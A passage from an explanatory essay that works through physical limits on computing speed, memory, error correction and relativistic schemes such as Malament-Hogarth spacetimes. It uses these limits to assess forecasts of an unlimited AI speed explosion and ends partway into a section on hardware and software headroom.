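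Real memories make this loop extremely long. A memory of just 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 configurations, and a one-kilogram computer running at Lloyd's maximum rate would need around 10^32 years to go through them all. But a machine that takes infinitely many steps before T would go through any finite number of configurations and still have infinitely many steps left.

The memory needed to avoid repetition grows slowly. N different steps need at least log₂ N bits, so one more bit is enough to double the length of the thought. A mind that also records every thought needs memory in proportion to N. But even log₂ N grows without limit as N does, and the Bekenstein bound allows unlimited memory only if size multiplied by energy is also unlimited.

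Four years is too short for that. A machine that expanded at the speed of light from the first day would have a radius of four light years at the end. The area limit allows a sphere of that size to hold about 2.5 × 10^103 bits. Two to that power is an enormous but finite number of steps.

Repetition would not stop the machine, so this argument does not refute (b) or (c). A mind could take infinitely many steps while having only finitely many different thoughts. Its subjective time would be endless in the sense that those thoughts would repeat forever.

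A steady supply of new input could prevent the loop, but a machine with fixed memory would then have to overwrite old contents to make room, and erasing them uses free energy. Quantum computers also avoid exact repetition, because n qubits have a continuous range of possible states. But no measurement can reliably tell more than 2^n of those states apart, so the additional states do not let a user read out an unlimited number of different thoughts.

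### Packing bits together

If a computer has ρ bits per cubic metre, neighbouring bits are about 1/ρ^(1/3) metres apart. Jordan pointed out that if signals travel at speed v, a gate that acts on two neighbours must take at least about

1/(ρ^(1/3) v)

Two bits chosen at random from a memory of n bits are roughly n^(1/3) times as far apart as neighbouring bits, and a signal takes proportionally longer to travel between them. Given a maximum density and a maximum signal speed, no gate acting on two bits can be arbitrarily fast. This rules out even claim (a) for a machine that needs such a gate at every step, including the low-energy computers Jordan designed.

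In Lloyd's one-litre computer, neighbouring bits are about 3.6 × 10^−12 metres apart, and light covers that distance in 1.2 × 10^−20 seconds. Each bit flips about once every 4 × 10^−20 seconds, so neighbouring bits can exchange signals within a single flip. But light needs about 3 × 10^−10 seconds to cross the whole computer, and in that time each bit flips about ten billion times. Lloyd uses the ratio of the crossing time to the flip time to measure how parallel a computer is.

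In a one-litre computer of this kind, a single line of thought can run fast only if it works mostly from nearby memory. If each step needs a fact from the far side of the machine, it can take only about three billion steps a second, no more than the clock rate of an ordinary laptop. A line of thought that needs only a million bits, packed at the same density, can go much faster, because a signal between two typical bits takes about 10^−18 seconds.

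In ordinary matter, light takes about 1.5 × 10^−18 seconds to travel between neighbouring atoms. Lloyd estimates that electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons allow about 10^15 operations per bit per second, or one every 10^−15 seconds. Each operation therefore takes much longer than a signal between neighbours, so signal delay at that scale is not the main obstacle.

### Squeezing the computer into a black hole

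Signals travel shorter distances in a smaller computer. In Lloyd's analysis, compressing a computer without changing its energy leaves the total number of operations per second the same but reduces its memory, so each bit flips more often.

His formula for radiation makes memory proportional to the fourth root of volume. If the radius shrinks tenfold, the computer keeps 18% of its memory, each bit flips 5.6 times as often, and signals cross in a tenth of the time. The number of times each bit flips during one crossing therefore falls by a factor of only 1.8, so the computer becomes more serial very slowly as it shrinks. Nobody knows how much memory is left at extreme densities.

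At the end of this process, the kilogram becomes a black hole more than 500 billion times smaller than a proton. Here physicists can again calculate the memory, from the area of the horizon:

| One kilogram | One litre | Black hole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory in bits | 2.1 × 10^31 | 3.8 × 10^16 |
| Total operations per second | 5.4 × 10^50 | 5.4 × 10^50 |
| Average time for a bit to flip | 4 × 10^−20 seconds | 7 × 10^−35 seconds |
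| Time for a signal to cross | 3 × 10^−10 seconds | 1.6 × 10^−35 seconds |

For the black hole, the crossing time is how long a signal takes to go around the horizon, as measured by a distant observer. A signal can now reach any other bit before the average bit has flipped once. In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd call the black hole "the ultimate serial computer".

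Black holes lose energy by radiating, and smaller ones lose it faster. Lloyd estimates that a one-kilogram black hole used as a computer would evaporate in about 10^−19 seconds, after at most 10^32 operations, or a few thousand trillion flips per bit. A larger hole would last longer, but the time each bit takes to flip grows in proportion to the hole's mass.

Nobody knows whether a black hole can compute anything useful. The programmer would have to encode the program in the matter that forms the hole and then recover the answer from its radiation. According to Reilly and Lloyd, the radiation is completely random at first, and the answer can't be recovered, even in principle, until half of the hole's lifetime has passed. Even then, decoding it might be beyond any practical computer.

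Jordan also warned against using gravity's limits on memory to calculate ρ and hence a maximum clock speed. The formula assumes that each bit has a definite location, which may not be true where quantum gravity matters. For the one-kilogram black hole, treated as a ball evenly filled with bits, the formula gives a minimum step of about 2 × 10^−41 seconds, roughly three million times shorter than the flip time in the table. The argument from density and signal speed is therefore much more reliable for computers made of matter than for black holes.

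### Estimates based on imperfect clocks

Two further estimates combine quantum mechanics with gravity. Both are heuristic, meaning that they rest on plausible reasoning without a full theory behind it.

Ng, in *Clocks, Computers, Black Holes, Spacetime Foam, and Holographic Principle*, started from the fact that a precise clock has to be heavy. If a clock is too light, quantum uncertainty blurs its position, and with it the moment at which light from it reaches the person reading it. To stay accurate to within a time t over a total running time T, its mass must be at least ħT/c²t². But a clock that is heavy and small enough to resolve short times may collapse into a black hole, which limits its mass to about c³t/G. Together these give

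T ≤ t³/t_P²

where t_P is the Planck time, about 5.4 × 10^−44 seconds. Ng then treated a computer as a clock that takes ν = 1/t steps per second, and took the number of ticks, T/t, as its number of bits, I. The result is

Iν² ≤ 1/t_P²

or roughly 10^86 per second squared. A machine with one bit could take at most about 10^43 steps a second, and one with a trillion bits about 10^37. Faster thought would then require less memory, when an endless series of new thoughts needs more of both.

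The bound applies only to what Ng calls simple computers, which do not divide their work among separate parts. Equating ticks with bits is also questionable, since a counter with I bits can run through 2^I ticks before it repeats. For a one-kilogram black hole, Lloyd's figure of 10^51 operations per second is a total for all 10^16 or so bits, and his rate for each bit is about 10^34. Ng believed that his own figure of 10^35 contradicted Lloyd's total, but the two accounts nearly agree if Ng's figure describes the whole memory changing together.

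Gambini, Porto and Pullin (2005) asked in *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* how the same imperfect clocks would affect a quantum computer. A gate has to run for an exact time, so a slightly inaccurate clock makes it turn the qubits slightly too far or not far enough. Averaged over many runs, the effect looks like random noise. This noise increases steeply with the energy in each gate, and the computer cannot send errors out faster than light can carry them.

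Gambini and colleagues found that a kilogram of matter in one litre can perform at most 10^47 operations per second when the work is spread over many gates, and 10^42 when all the energy goes into one operation at a time. Lloyd's limit is about 5 × 10^50 in both cases. Gambini and colleagues assumed a particular limit on the accuracy of clocks, for which there was only theoretical evidence, so their numbers are much less certain than the speed of light. Noise lowers the limit most for serial work, which a speed explosion depends on.

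### The cost of erasing

In 1961 Rolf Landauer identified erasing information as the step in computing that must release heat. An AND gate returns 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so someone who sees the 0 cannot tell which pair went in. The basic laws of physics never merge different states in this way, so the missing information must go somewhere else. If nothing in the computer records it, it ends up in the random motion of atoms. Erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. Present chips release tens of thousands of times more per operation.

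If a thinking machine erases at least one bit at every step and releases the heat into surroundings at a fixed temperature, each step requires a minimum amount of energy, however fast the machine runs. In the doubling series, each generation would need at least as much energy for its two subjective years as the last, so an infinite series would need an infinite amount.

However, Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. Yves Lecerf in 1963 and Charles Bennett in 1973 independently showed that a computer can work without erasing information if it is reversible, meaning that it uses only steps it could undo. For example, the Toffoli gate takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. Applying the gate twice restores the original bits, so it erases no information. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the first two.

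A machine that may not erase data fills up with intermediate results. Bennett's solution was to run the program, copy the answer into blank memory and then run the program backwards, which returns all the working memory to its starting state. Lloyd describes how the energy for each gate can come from a battery and go back into it afterwards. In principle, then, a long calculation need not release any heat.

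A reversible machine can still run out of memory. Each answer it keeps uses up blank bits, which it can recover only by erasing something. Because a reversible step never merges two configurations, a closed reversible machine with finite memory must eventually return to its starting state and repeat the same loop. A mind running on it would then have no memory of anything it had thought since the start.

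### The cost of correcting errors

Real machines also make mistakes, and correcting a mistake is a form of erasing. The machine has to locate the faulty bit, and repairing it leaves a record of the error. Because this record is random, no program can remove it. The machine must either store it or push it out into the environment, which takes at least the energy set by Landauer's limit. Either way, it needs fresh low-entropy bits, which are bits in a known state such as all zeros.

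Reilly and Lloyd calculate how many. If each step goes wrong with a small probability ε, it adds about ε log₂(1/ε) bits of entropy. Over N steps the machine needs at least about

N ε log₂(1/ε)

fresh bits. The number grows in proportion to N for any fixed error rate above zero, even in a perfectly reversible computer.

With one error in every 10^15 steps, a machine uses up only one fresh bit per 20 trillion steps. At room temperature, a kilogram of fuel converted entirely into useful work would power about 6 × 10^50 steps, enough for roughly one second at Lloyd's maximum rate.

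At such speeds, getting rid of errors is a bigger problem than supplying the energy to correct them. Lloyd worked out how fast his one-litre computer could radiate errors from its surface. Even glowing at nearly 600 million degrees, it could tolerate at most about one error in ten billion operations. It would then need a power supply of 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. He took this to suggest that such computers would have to run well below the maximum speed.

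A black hole cannot discard its errors while it computes. Reilly and Lloyd compare the number of operations it performs in its lifetime with the number of bits it can hold, and conclude that its error rate must be below about (m_P/M)², where M is its mass and m_P is the Planck mass, about 2 × 10^−8 kilograms. For a one-kilogram black hole, this is one error in 2,000 trillion operations. The limit is stricter for larger black holes, and Reilly and Lloyd describe the problem as apparently intractable.

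The decisive assumption for infinite thought is that the error rate ε stays above some fixed level. If it does, infinitely many reliable steps need infinitely many fresh bits, which no finite store of free energy (energy available to do work) can provide. If the error rate instead halves whenever the machine doubles its speed, the whole infinite series of generations needs only about twice as many fresh bits as the first generation. Errors caused by outside disturbances would fall this way if the disturbances struck at a steady rate per second, because a faster machine would fit more steps between them. Errors from the gates themselves would not fall this way, since each step brings a new chance of failure however little time it takes.

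## The proposal to use curved spacetime

A computer that runs for ever at an ordinary speed takes infinitely many steps without exceeding any limit on operations per second, but nobody can wait for the result. General relativity seems to offer a way round this, because two clocks that part and later meet can show different times. Proper time is the time measured by a clock carried along a path through spacetime. If the computer's path has infinite proper time and its user's path has a finite one, the user might receive the result of an endless calculation within a few hours.

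The curved-spacetime proposal is the strongest case that physics allows infinitely many steps. In *Non-Turing Computers and Non-Turing Computability*, Hogarth (1994) thought that machines whose parts speed up without limit or shrink to nothing presumably break the laws of physics, whatever those laws turn out to be. A computer that takes one step per second breaks no law about speed, however long it runs.

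### An endless past

The proposal needs a special kind of spacetime. An event is a point in space at a particular moment. A spacetime is Malament-Hogarth if it contains an event q and a path such that

1. a clock carried along the path measures an infinite proper time, and
2. a signal sent from any point on the path can reach q.

The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky published a version of the idea in 1990. David Malament and Mark Hogarth developed it, and *Forever is a Day* (Earman and Norton, 1993) gave Malament–Hogarth spacetimes their name. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a user called Alice travels to q in a finite time on her own clock, while the computer follows the endless path.

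Flat spacetime, which has no gravity, does not qualify. A computer that runs for ever there never stops sending signals, so at any given time Alice has received signals from only a finite part of its run.

In their simplest example, Earman and Norton removed a single point r from flat spacetime and stretched time and distance around it by a factor that rises to infinity at r. Suppose a computer heading for r would arrive in an hour without the stretching. The time that passes on its own clock is the stretching factor summed over that hour. If the factor grows as 1/(time left), the total is infinite, as in the p = 1 case of the speed explosion. Alice passes to one side of r, where nothing is stretched, and receives every signal from the computer soon after the hour is up.

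The computer never reaches Alice, because its path has no end. Every message she receives comes from a machine that has taken only finitely many steps. She can learn about the whole infinite run only from receiving no signal. If the computer was set to signal as soon as a program stopped, and she has heard nothing by q, then the program never stops. Claims (a) and (b) hold on Alice's clock, since the rate at which news of further steps reaches her grows without limit. Claim (c) fails, because no mind that has done all the thinking ever reaches her.

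A single computer that runs forever, like a Zeno machine with a single flag, cannot settle whether some number stands in a given relation to every number. Hogarth showed that a spacetime with an infinite string of Malament-Hogarth regions, all in the past of one event, would settle the question by allowing a separate endless search for each candidate number. Strings of such strings would settle still harder questions, up to every statement of ordinary arithmetic.

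Nothing known in nature creates a point like r, so defenders of the proposal looked for solutions of Einstein's equations that have the same property without such tampering, and found some familiar ones.

### Anti-de Sitter space

Anti-de Sitter space is the simplest solution of Einstein's equations with a negative cosmological constant, which means that empty space itself pulls things together. Light can travel out to infinity and back in a finite time, as measured by someone who stays near the centre. The round trip takes πL/c, where L is the characteristic length of the space, or about 3.1 years if L is one light year.

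In the simplest scheme, Alice stays near the centre while the computer accelerates outwards for ever. By her clock, it reaches the edge of space after about half of the 3.1 years, though its own clock never stops. Its last signals return during the other half.

The computer needs infinite fuel, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, citing a 1985 result by Malament. A rocket that accelerates steadily has to burn a fixed fraction of its remaining mass every second, so its mass shrinks exponentially without end. Our universe also seems to have the opposite kind of cosmological constant from the one the proposal requires, since its expansion is speeding up.

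### Falling into a rotating black hole

*Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times* (Etesi and Németi, 2002) describes a scheme that needs no fuel. It uses a rotating black hole, the kind a collapsing star should normally leave behind. A rotating black hole has two horizons, and anything that crosses the outer one has to keep moving inwards until it reaches the inner one. Beyond the inner horizon, a traveller can avoid the ring-shaped singularity.

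Alice falls in while the computer stays outside in a stable circular orbit. Both move freely under gravity, so neither needs an engine. If Alice's angular momentum lies within a certain range, she reaches the inner horizon at a point whose past contains the computer's entire endless future. For a black hole of ten million solar masses, the trip from the outer horizon to the inner one takes at most a few minutes on her clock.

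The proposal requires a black hole that rotates or has electric charge. In a hole with neither, Alice hits the singularity before any light that the computer sends after a certain moment can reach her. She therefore doesn't see the whole future of the universe, even though a falling clock appears to an outside observer to slow down and almost stop at the horizon. In a rotating or charged hole, the inner horizon is in her way instead of the singularity.

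In Etesi and Németi's example, the computer tests whether the standard axioms of set theory, on which most of mathematics rests, are consistent. If they are, Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that they cannot prove their own consistency. The computer derives one theorem after another and sends a signal if it finds a contradiction. Alice carries a copy of the program. She can calculate roughly which theorem the computer had reached from the arrival time of a signal, and then check it herself. If she reaches the inner horizon without having received a genuine signal, she knows that the axioms are consistent.

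### Memory and fuel

The computer still needs memory and energy. An endless run gives it time to collect more, unlike a four-year speed explosion. It needs little extra memory to avoid repeating itself, but it needs an unlimited supply of free energy to correct errors unless its error rate keeps falling. If the expansion of our universe keeps accelerating, the computer can reach only a finite amount of matter. A computer that kept growing would also eventually disturb the black hole, but Etesi and Németi treat the computer as a point too light to do so.

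Defenders reply that even an ordinary Turing machine needs unlimited tape and time, as the NYU slides note. Hogarth asks what the laws of physics permit, and these laws do not fix how much matter a universe contains. Etesi and Németi likewise separate what a physical theory allows from what anyone could do in our universe. This reply is fair as a point about the theory of computing, but it does not help with a forecast about AI, which depends on the actual supply of matter and energy.

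### Blueshift

If the computer shines a steady light at Alice, she receives infinitely many wave crests in a finite time, so the light's frequency and energy must rise without limit. Etesi and Németi reply that the computer needs to send at most one short coded message, which carries a finite amount of energy however strongly gravity amplifies it.

This does not remove radiation from other sources, such as starlight and stray heat, which also fall into the hole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, in anti-de Sitter space the slightest thermal noise would eventually drown out the computer's signals. If a late message could get lost in this way, Alice could no longer conclude from silence that the computer had sent nothing. For black holes, Etesi and Németi cite calculations by Lior Burko and Amos Ori in which Alice absorbs a finite amount of radiation, though Etesi and Németi concede that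 such energetic light might create many new particles around her.

The NYU slides describe a spacetime, due to Robert Geroch and Malament, that avoids the blueshift. The computer passes through an infinite series of small spheres instead of one stretched region. Each sphere gives it one extra unit of time, and the gaps between the spheres are not stretched. If the computer sends messages only from the gaps, they arrive at their normal frequency. But this is another artificially constructed spacetime, and the slides leave open how realistic it is.

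### The inner horizon

The amplified radiation also has its own gravity. In an empty universe, the inner horizon is smooth and Alice can cross it, but with even a little extra matter or radiation, energy piles up there and the curvature of spacetime becomes infinite. Physicists call this effect mass inflation, and many concluded that nobody could cross the inner horizon.

Etesi and Németi answer with calculations by Ori, which suggest that the singularity is weak. The curvature goes to infinity so briefly that the total stretching stays finite. For a black hole of ten million solar masses and an initial disturbance a million years old, an object crossing the inner horizon changes its length by at most one part in 10^55. The proposal only requires Alice to survive until she reaches the horizon, because all the signals arrive before then.

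The scheme is weakest at the end of the observer's fall. The later the computer sends a signal, the less time she has left when it arrives, and that time shrinks exponentially. If the black hole has the mass of ten million Suns and spins at 90% of the maximum rate, her remaining time falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, roughly every two minutes outside. After about four hours, it is shorter than the Planck time of 5 × 10^−44 seconds. All the signals the computer sends after that, however long it runs, reach her within that remaining time.

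Etesi and Németi saw a problem of this kind and suggested that Alice could keep retuning her clock, because in Ng's formula a clock that has to run for a shorter time can be more accurate. But once she has less than the Planck time left, the smallest possible error under the formula is longer than the time remaining. Etesi and Németi concede that the scheme may fail if the Planck time is the shortest meaningful time.

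They also concede that black holes evaporate. A black hole with the mass of ten million Suns would take around 10^88 years to do so. This would prevent the computer from running forever, but the timing problem would interfere long before then.

### Unpredictable events

In most of the spacetimes that physicists use, the complete state of the universe at one moment determines everything that happens later. Physicists call such a spacetime globally hyperbolic. No Malament-Hogarth spacetime has this property, and the NYU slides include a short proof. In a globally hyperbolic spacetime, if a traveller can get from one event to another, some route between them takes the longest proper time. But no route to q takes the longest proper time, because a traveller can always stay with the computer for another year before setting off to meet Alice.

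Influences that no earlier data could predict can therefore reach Alice at q. Earman objected that she could not tell the computer's signal from one that came out of a singularity unless she could measure directions with infinite precision. Etesi and Németi answer that she can detect a false signal by checking it with the agreed code and the copy of the program. This check does not help if something unpredictable has blocked a true signal.

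Roger Penrose conjectured that such breakdowns do not occur in nature. One version of this idea, strong cosmic censorship, says that every physically reasonable spacetime is globally hyperbolic, which would rule out the proposal. A form of the converse may also hold. According to *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012), every spacetime that is not globally hyperbolic has a generalised form of the Malament-Hogarth property.

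Hogarth left the matter to the debate on cosmic censorship. Manchak (2009), in *On the Possibility of Supertasks in General Relativity*, examined whether the proposal could escape its physical problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he found examples that avoid infinite fuel, infinite blueshift and time travel, but they contain "holes" in spacetime that may also be unphysical. He later argued in *Malament-Hogarth Machines* that general relativity allows a kind of machine that would bring about a suitable spacetime. The encyclopedia still described the question as open in 2022.

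### Borsten and Kim's bound

The schemes described so far use relativity without quantum theory. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (Borsten and Kim, 2026) examines how quantum effects would change them. It measures success by the time advantage α, the computer's proper time divided by the observer's. Without quantum effects, a Malament-Hogarth spacetime would give an infinite α.

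The proposal starts with flat spacetime, where α is finite but can be as large as one likes. This is the twin paradox, in which a twin who flies away and returns is younger than the one who stayed at home. Alice has to be the twin who accelerates and the computer the one who coasts, because less time passes for the twin who accelerates.

If she accelerates at a steady rate a for a time τ on her clock, while the computer coasts between the same two events, the gain is

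α = sinh(x)/x, where x = aτ/2c

For large x this grows almost as fast as e^x, so doubling the length of the trip roughly squares the gain. Relativity alone sets no limit on it. But quantum field theory predicts that an accelerating observer finds empty space warm, an effect named after the physicist William Unruh. The temperature is T = ħa/2πck. Substituting T for a makes x equal to πkTτ/ħ. Since sinh(x)/x is never more than e^x, the result in units where ħ, c and k are all 1 is

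ln α ≤ πTτ

Here T is the highest temperature that Alice can survive. Borsten and Kim measure the gain in e-folds (multiplications by e), so the bound allows her at most πT e-folds per unit of time.

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the bound is 1.2 × 10^14 e-folds per second. After one second, α could be a number with more than 50 trillion digits. Reaching this rate would require Alice to accelerate at about 7 × 10^22 metres per second squared, several billion trillion times the acceleration of gravity on Earth, which would crush her long before the heat could harm her. The bound rules out an infinite gain in a finite time, but it is far too loose to limit any journey a person could survive.

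A survivable journey gains much less. Suppose Alice accelerates at the strength of Earth's gravity, turns round halfway and arrives home at rest after 20 years on her clock. About 340 years have passed on Earth, so α is 17. The Unruh temperature during the trip is 4 × 10^−20 kelvin.

Borsten and Kim repeat the analysis for other kinds of motion and other spacetimes. In the table, R is the radius of a circular path, L is the characteristic length of the spacetime, and E is the highest impact energy the computer can survive.

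| Setting | Main obstacle | Time advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat space, straight line | Radiation heats the observer | up to e^(πTτ) |
| Flat space, circular path | Radiation heats the observer | √(1 + aR), however long the trip |
| De Sitter space | Radiation heats the observer | at most 2πTL |
| Anti-de Sitter space | Radiation destroys the computer | up to about e^(4Eτ) |
| One fall into a rotating black hole | Radiation destroys the computer | finite but potentially enormous |

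De Sitter space, the opposite of anti-de Sitter space, expands at an accelerating rate. If dark energy keeps its present density, our universe will come to resemble a de Sitter space with L of about 17 billion light years. The gain at room temperature could then not exceed about 10^32, even on an endless journey.

They also consider a universe in which space closes on itself, so that Alice can circle round and meet the computer again without accelerating. She therefore feels no Unruh radiation, and her speed can be as close to that of light as she likes. But quantum fields in a closed space have a small energy even when the space is empty, known as the Casimir effect, and the faster Alice travels, the more of this energy she measures. If she can survive only a limited amount of it, her gain is again finite.

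### How long the computer survives

In the anti-de Sitter scheme, the accelerating computer is the one exposed to the radiation, whose temperature stays constant. Borsten and Kim accept that a machine could work in such conditions for a very long time. In an infinite time, however, it will almost certainly be hit by a particle that destroys it. In a heat bath at temperature T, the chance that a given particle has an energy above E is about e^(−E/T), so a machine that can survive impacts of up to 100T would typically last for e^100, or about 3 × 10^43, collisions.

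This argument assumes that the computer never gets tougher. If the energy it could survive grew in proportion to the logarithm of its age, with a large enough constant of proportionality, dangerous collisions would become so rare that it would have some chance of lasting for ever. This growth is slow but endless, and no known material could sustain it. Borsten and Kim's estimate is therefore convincing for a computer with a fixed design, but less so for one that keeps rebuilding itself.

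For the rotating black hole, Borsten and Kim must first deal with evaporation. A black hole might avoid evaporation if it carried a charge it could not lose. To rule this out, they rely on the "swampland" conjectures, unproved proposals about which theories can be combined with quantum gravity. One of them, the weak-gravity conjecture, implies that a black hole can always lose electric charge and similar charges.

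The other way to preserve the hole is to surround it with radiation at its own temperature, so that it absorbs as much energy as it loses. This radiation also surrounds the orbiting computer, and a particle will eventually destroy it. But a large black hole is extremely cold, at about 4 × 10^−15 kelvin in the example with the mass of ten million Suns. Even a computer that a single photon of visible light could destroy would typically survive more than e^(10^18) collisions.

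So a single fall can still give a finite α far beyond what the flat-space formula allows in the same time. Borsten and Kim's limit applies to the average over a long period, so Alice would break it only if she could repeat the fall. In the idealised solution she could, because another universe with another black hole lies beyond the inner horizon.

To prevent this, they use a second unproved idea, the no-transmission principle of Netta Engelhardt and Gary Horowitz. In some theories of quantum gravity, a universe corresponds to a quantum system without gravity on its boundary. The universes on either side of the inner horizon would correspond to two systems that do not interact, so no signal should be able to pass between them. The inner horizon would then burn up anyone who tried to cross it. Borsten and Kim add that mathematical results on disturbed black holes also show that spacetime there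 becomes too rough for its curvature to be defined in the usual way.

The flat-space bound follows from standard quantum field theory, but the long-run limit for black holes depends on conjectures that may be false. The huge gain from a single fall is also doubtful, because the estimate does not account for whether Alice can resolve signals that arrive in less than a Planck time. If she cannot, she gets only about four hours of computing from the black hole of ten million solar masses.

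### Observers made of information

Borsten and Kim assume that Alice has a body with mass, which excludes an observer who travels at the speed of light. If a scanner could record her mind as data, a transmitter could send the data to a distant mirror and back. She would experience no time on the way, so her time advantage for that trip would be infinite.

This is hardly exotic for an AI, because a program is already data. It could transmit itself to a star 500 light years away and back, and find that other computers had been working for a thousand years. It could get the same result at home by saving its state, switching off and restarting a thousand years later.

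The infinite α comes from dividing a thousand years by zero. The computers still take only finitely many steps, and anyone who stays awake must wait a thousand years for them. A large time advantage is therefore different from a large subjective speed-up, which compares a machine's thinking with the calendar time that everyone else also experiences.

### People who stay on Earth

In all of these schemes that rely on motion or a black hole, the person who wants the answer must travel while the computer stays behind. Sending the AI away would have the opposite effect, because a travelling computer computes less per Earth year.

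The rotating black hole would not help people on Earth either. Measured in Earth time, the orbiting computer runs at its ordinary speed and never finishes. Alice may learn the answer, but after crossing the outer horizon she cannot send it to anyone outside. An AI that fell in instead of her would face the same problem. For humanity to benefit, everyone would have to fall in and leave the computer in orbit. If Borsten and Kim are right about the inner horizon, nobody would survive to use the answer.

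People who stay on Earth can get a relativistic speed-up only by moving the computer to a place where clocks run faster. Gravity and the Earth's motion slow our clocks slightly, so a computer at rest far outside the solar system would gain about half a second of computing time a year, but each of its answers would take years to arrive.

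## How far the doublings could go

In Chalmers's four-year series, each doubling of speed takes two subjective years. After n doublings, the machines have done 2n years of thinking, and 4/2^n calendar years remain. A ceiling on serial speed stops the series at a definite n, which depends on the starting speed in steps per second. If a neuron takes about 100 steps per second, and a machine thinking at the human pace does the same, then a ceiling of S steps per second allows log₂(S/100) doublings. The figure of 100 is a round number chosen for the calculation, not a measurement of how fast people think.

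### Doublings before each ceiling

If every step of thought needs one light-speed signal across a 10 cm machine, the machine can take at most 3 × 10^9 steps per second, or 30 million times the assumed human rate. It reaches this limit after just under 25 doublings and 50 subjective years, about four seconds before the four years end.

A machine whose steps use only neighbouring bits could go faster. Lloyd puts the limit at about 10^15 operations per second for each bit in ordinary matter, and about 10^19 for each bit in a one-litre computer that has turned all its mass into radiation. The last row of the table assumes one step per Planck time. Without a theory of quantum gravity, nobody knows what a shorter step would mean.

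| Ceiling | Steps per second | Doublings | Subjective years | Time left in the four years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One signal across 10 cm per step | 3 × 10^9 | 24.8 | 50 | 4.2 seconds |
| One bit in ordinary matter | 10^15 | 43.2 | 86 | 13 microseconds |
| One bit in Lloyd's one-litre computer | 10^19 | 56.5 | 113 | 1.3 nanoseconds |
| One step per Planck time | 1.9 × 10^43 | 137.1 | 274 | 7 × 10^−34 seconds |

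The highest ceiling is more than 10^33 times the lowest, but it allows only five and a half times as much thinking. Raising any ceiling a thousandfold adds ten doublings, or 20 subjective years.

The result depends just as little on the assumed 100 steps per second. Starting from 1,000 would remove 3.3 doublings from every row. The correction may need to be larger if a machine has to take many steps in sequence to do what a neuron does in one. If it needs 1,000, the 10 cm machine stops after 15 doublings and 30 subjective years, with 70 minutes to go.

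The third row is not an absolute limit, because matter can change state faster when more energy is concentrated in one place. Lloyd's example is a collision between two heavy nuclei in the accelerator at Brookhaven, which he estimates amounts to about 10,000 operations on 10,000 bits, at 10^−29 seconds per operation. But the collision lasts only 10^−25 seconds, and people would learn little from the computation except about nuclear collisions.

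A machine that reaches its ceiling keeps thinking at that speed. After n doublings, its speed-up is 2^n and 4/2^n years remain before the end date, so it fits in exactly four more subjective years, whatever the ceiling. The 10 cm machine has therefore done about 54 years of thinking by the end date. It adds another year roughly every second from then on, so its total has doubled a minute later.

### A fixed delay for each generation

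The table assumes that each new machine exists as soon as somebody has designed it. After ten doublings, the design work takes 17 hours of external time, and making and testing the hardware would have to take no time at all. Suppose instead that every generation needs some minimum time d for this, measured in calendar years. Then N doublings take

4 × (1 − 1/2^N) + Nd

years. The first term never reaches 4, but the second grows without limit as N does, so there is no date by which infinitely many generations have arrived. By any date t, at most t/d generations can have been built, and the speed-up is at most 2^(t/d). Speed therefore at most doubles every d, and any positive d removes the infinity.

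If d is one month, the first few generations arrive only slightly late. The fifth doubling brings the speed-up to 32, and designing the next machine then takes 23 days, which is less than the month needed to build it. After that, growth is close to a steady doubling every month:

| Doublings | Speed-up | Time with no delay | Time with a one-month delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 32 | 3 years 10½ months | 4 years 3½ months |
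| 10 | about 1,000 | 34 hours short of 4 years | 4 years 10 months |
| 20 | about 1 million | 2 minutes short of 4 years | 5 years 8 months |
| 25 | about 34 million | 4 seconds short of 4 years | 6 years 1 month |

At this rate, the machines would reach the 10^19 ceiling in less than nine years and the Planck frequency in about 15. The one-month delay removes the infinity, but speed still grows 4,096-fold every year.

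A very short delay hardly changes the curve. If d were one second, the 25th doubling would come about 21 seconds after the four-year mark instead of four seconds before it. So the proof is a strong argument against an infinite speed-up, but it does little to rule out an enormous one, which depends on how long d is.

The delay also gives the machines far more time to think. While a factory spends a month on the next generation, a machine running about 1,000 times as fast as a person experiences about 85 subjective years. The waits before the 25th doubling add up to 2.8 million subjective years, compared with the 50 years of design work in the original series.

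With that much time to spare, the machines might plan several doublings ahead and put them into one new chip. Speed could then more than double every d. It would still be finite at every date, because only finitely many generations would have been built by then, each with a finite gain.

The same reasoning applies to smooth growth. Suppose the rate of improvement at each moment depends on how fast the machines were thinking at least a time d earlier. During the first interval of length d, those earlier speeds are already fixed and finite, so the speed stays finite. The same argument then applies to each later interval in turn, so the speed can rise extremely steeply but cannot become infinite in a finite time.

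Infinitely many doublings could fit into a finite time only if the delay d also shrank towards zero. If d halved with every generation, for example, the delays would add up to only twice the first one. Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario relied on something like this, with robots fast enough to keep up with the engineers. But a new machine has to receive at least one signal before anyone can say it works, and in a 10 cm machine that takes a third of a nanosecond. As long as the machines have some minimum size, d has a minimum too.

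Present delays are much longer. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, took nine months to develop, which Shilov (2026) calls ultra-fast in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count from when OpenAI began hiring the team and get about 16 months to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. They also call this extremely fast. If all nine months were a fixed delay, 25 doublings would take almost 23 years. But some of that time went into design work that faster minds could shorten, so the fixed part is smaller.

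Software can improve without a new chip. Harris (2026) reports in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that OpenAI used its own internal models to make GPT-6 Astra run faster on existing Nvidia hardware. This is a small example of AI being used to speed up AI.

Some of the fastest hardware loses this advantage. The startup Taalas builds a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, into the silicon itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026), anything more than a small add-on to the model requires a new chip, so larger software improvements have to wait for one to be manufactured.

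### Headroom in software, chips and energy

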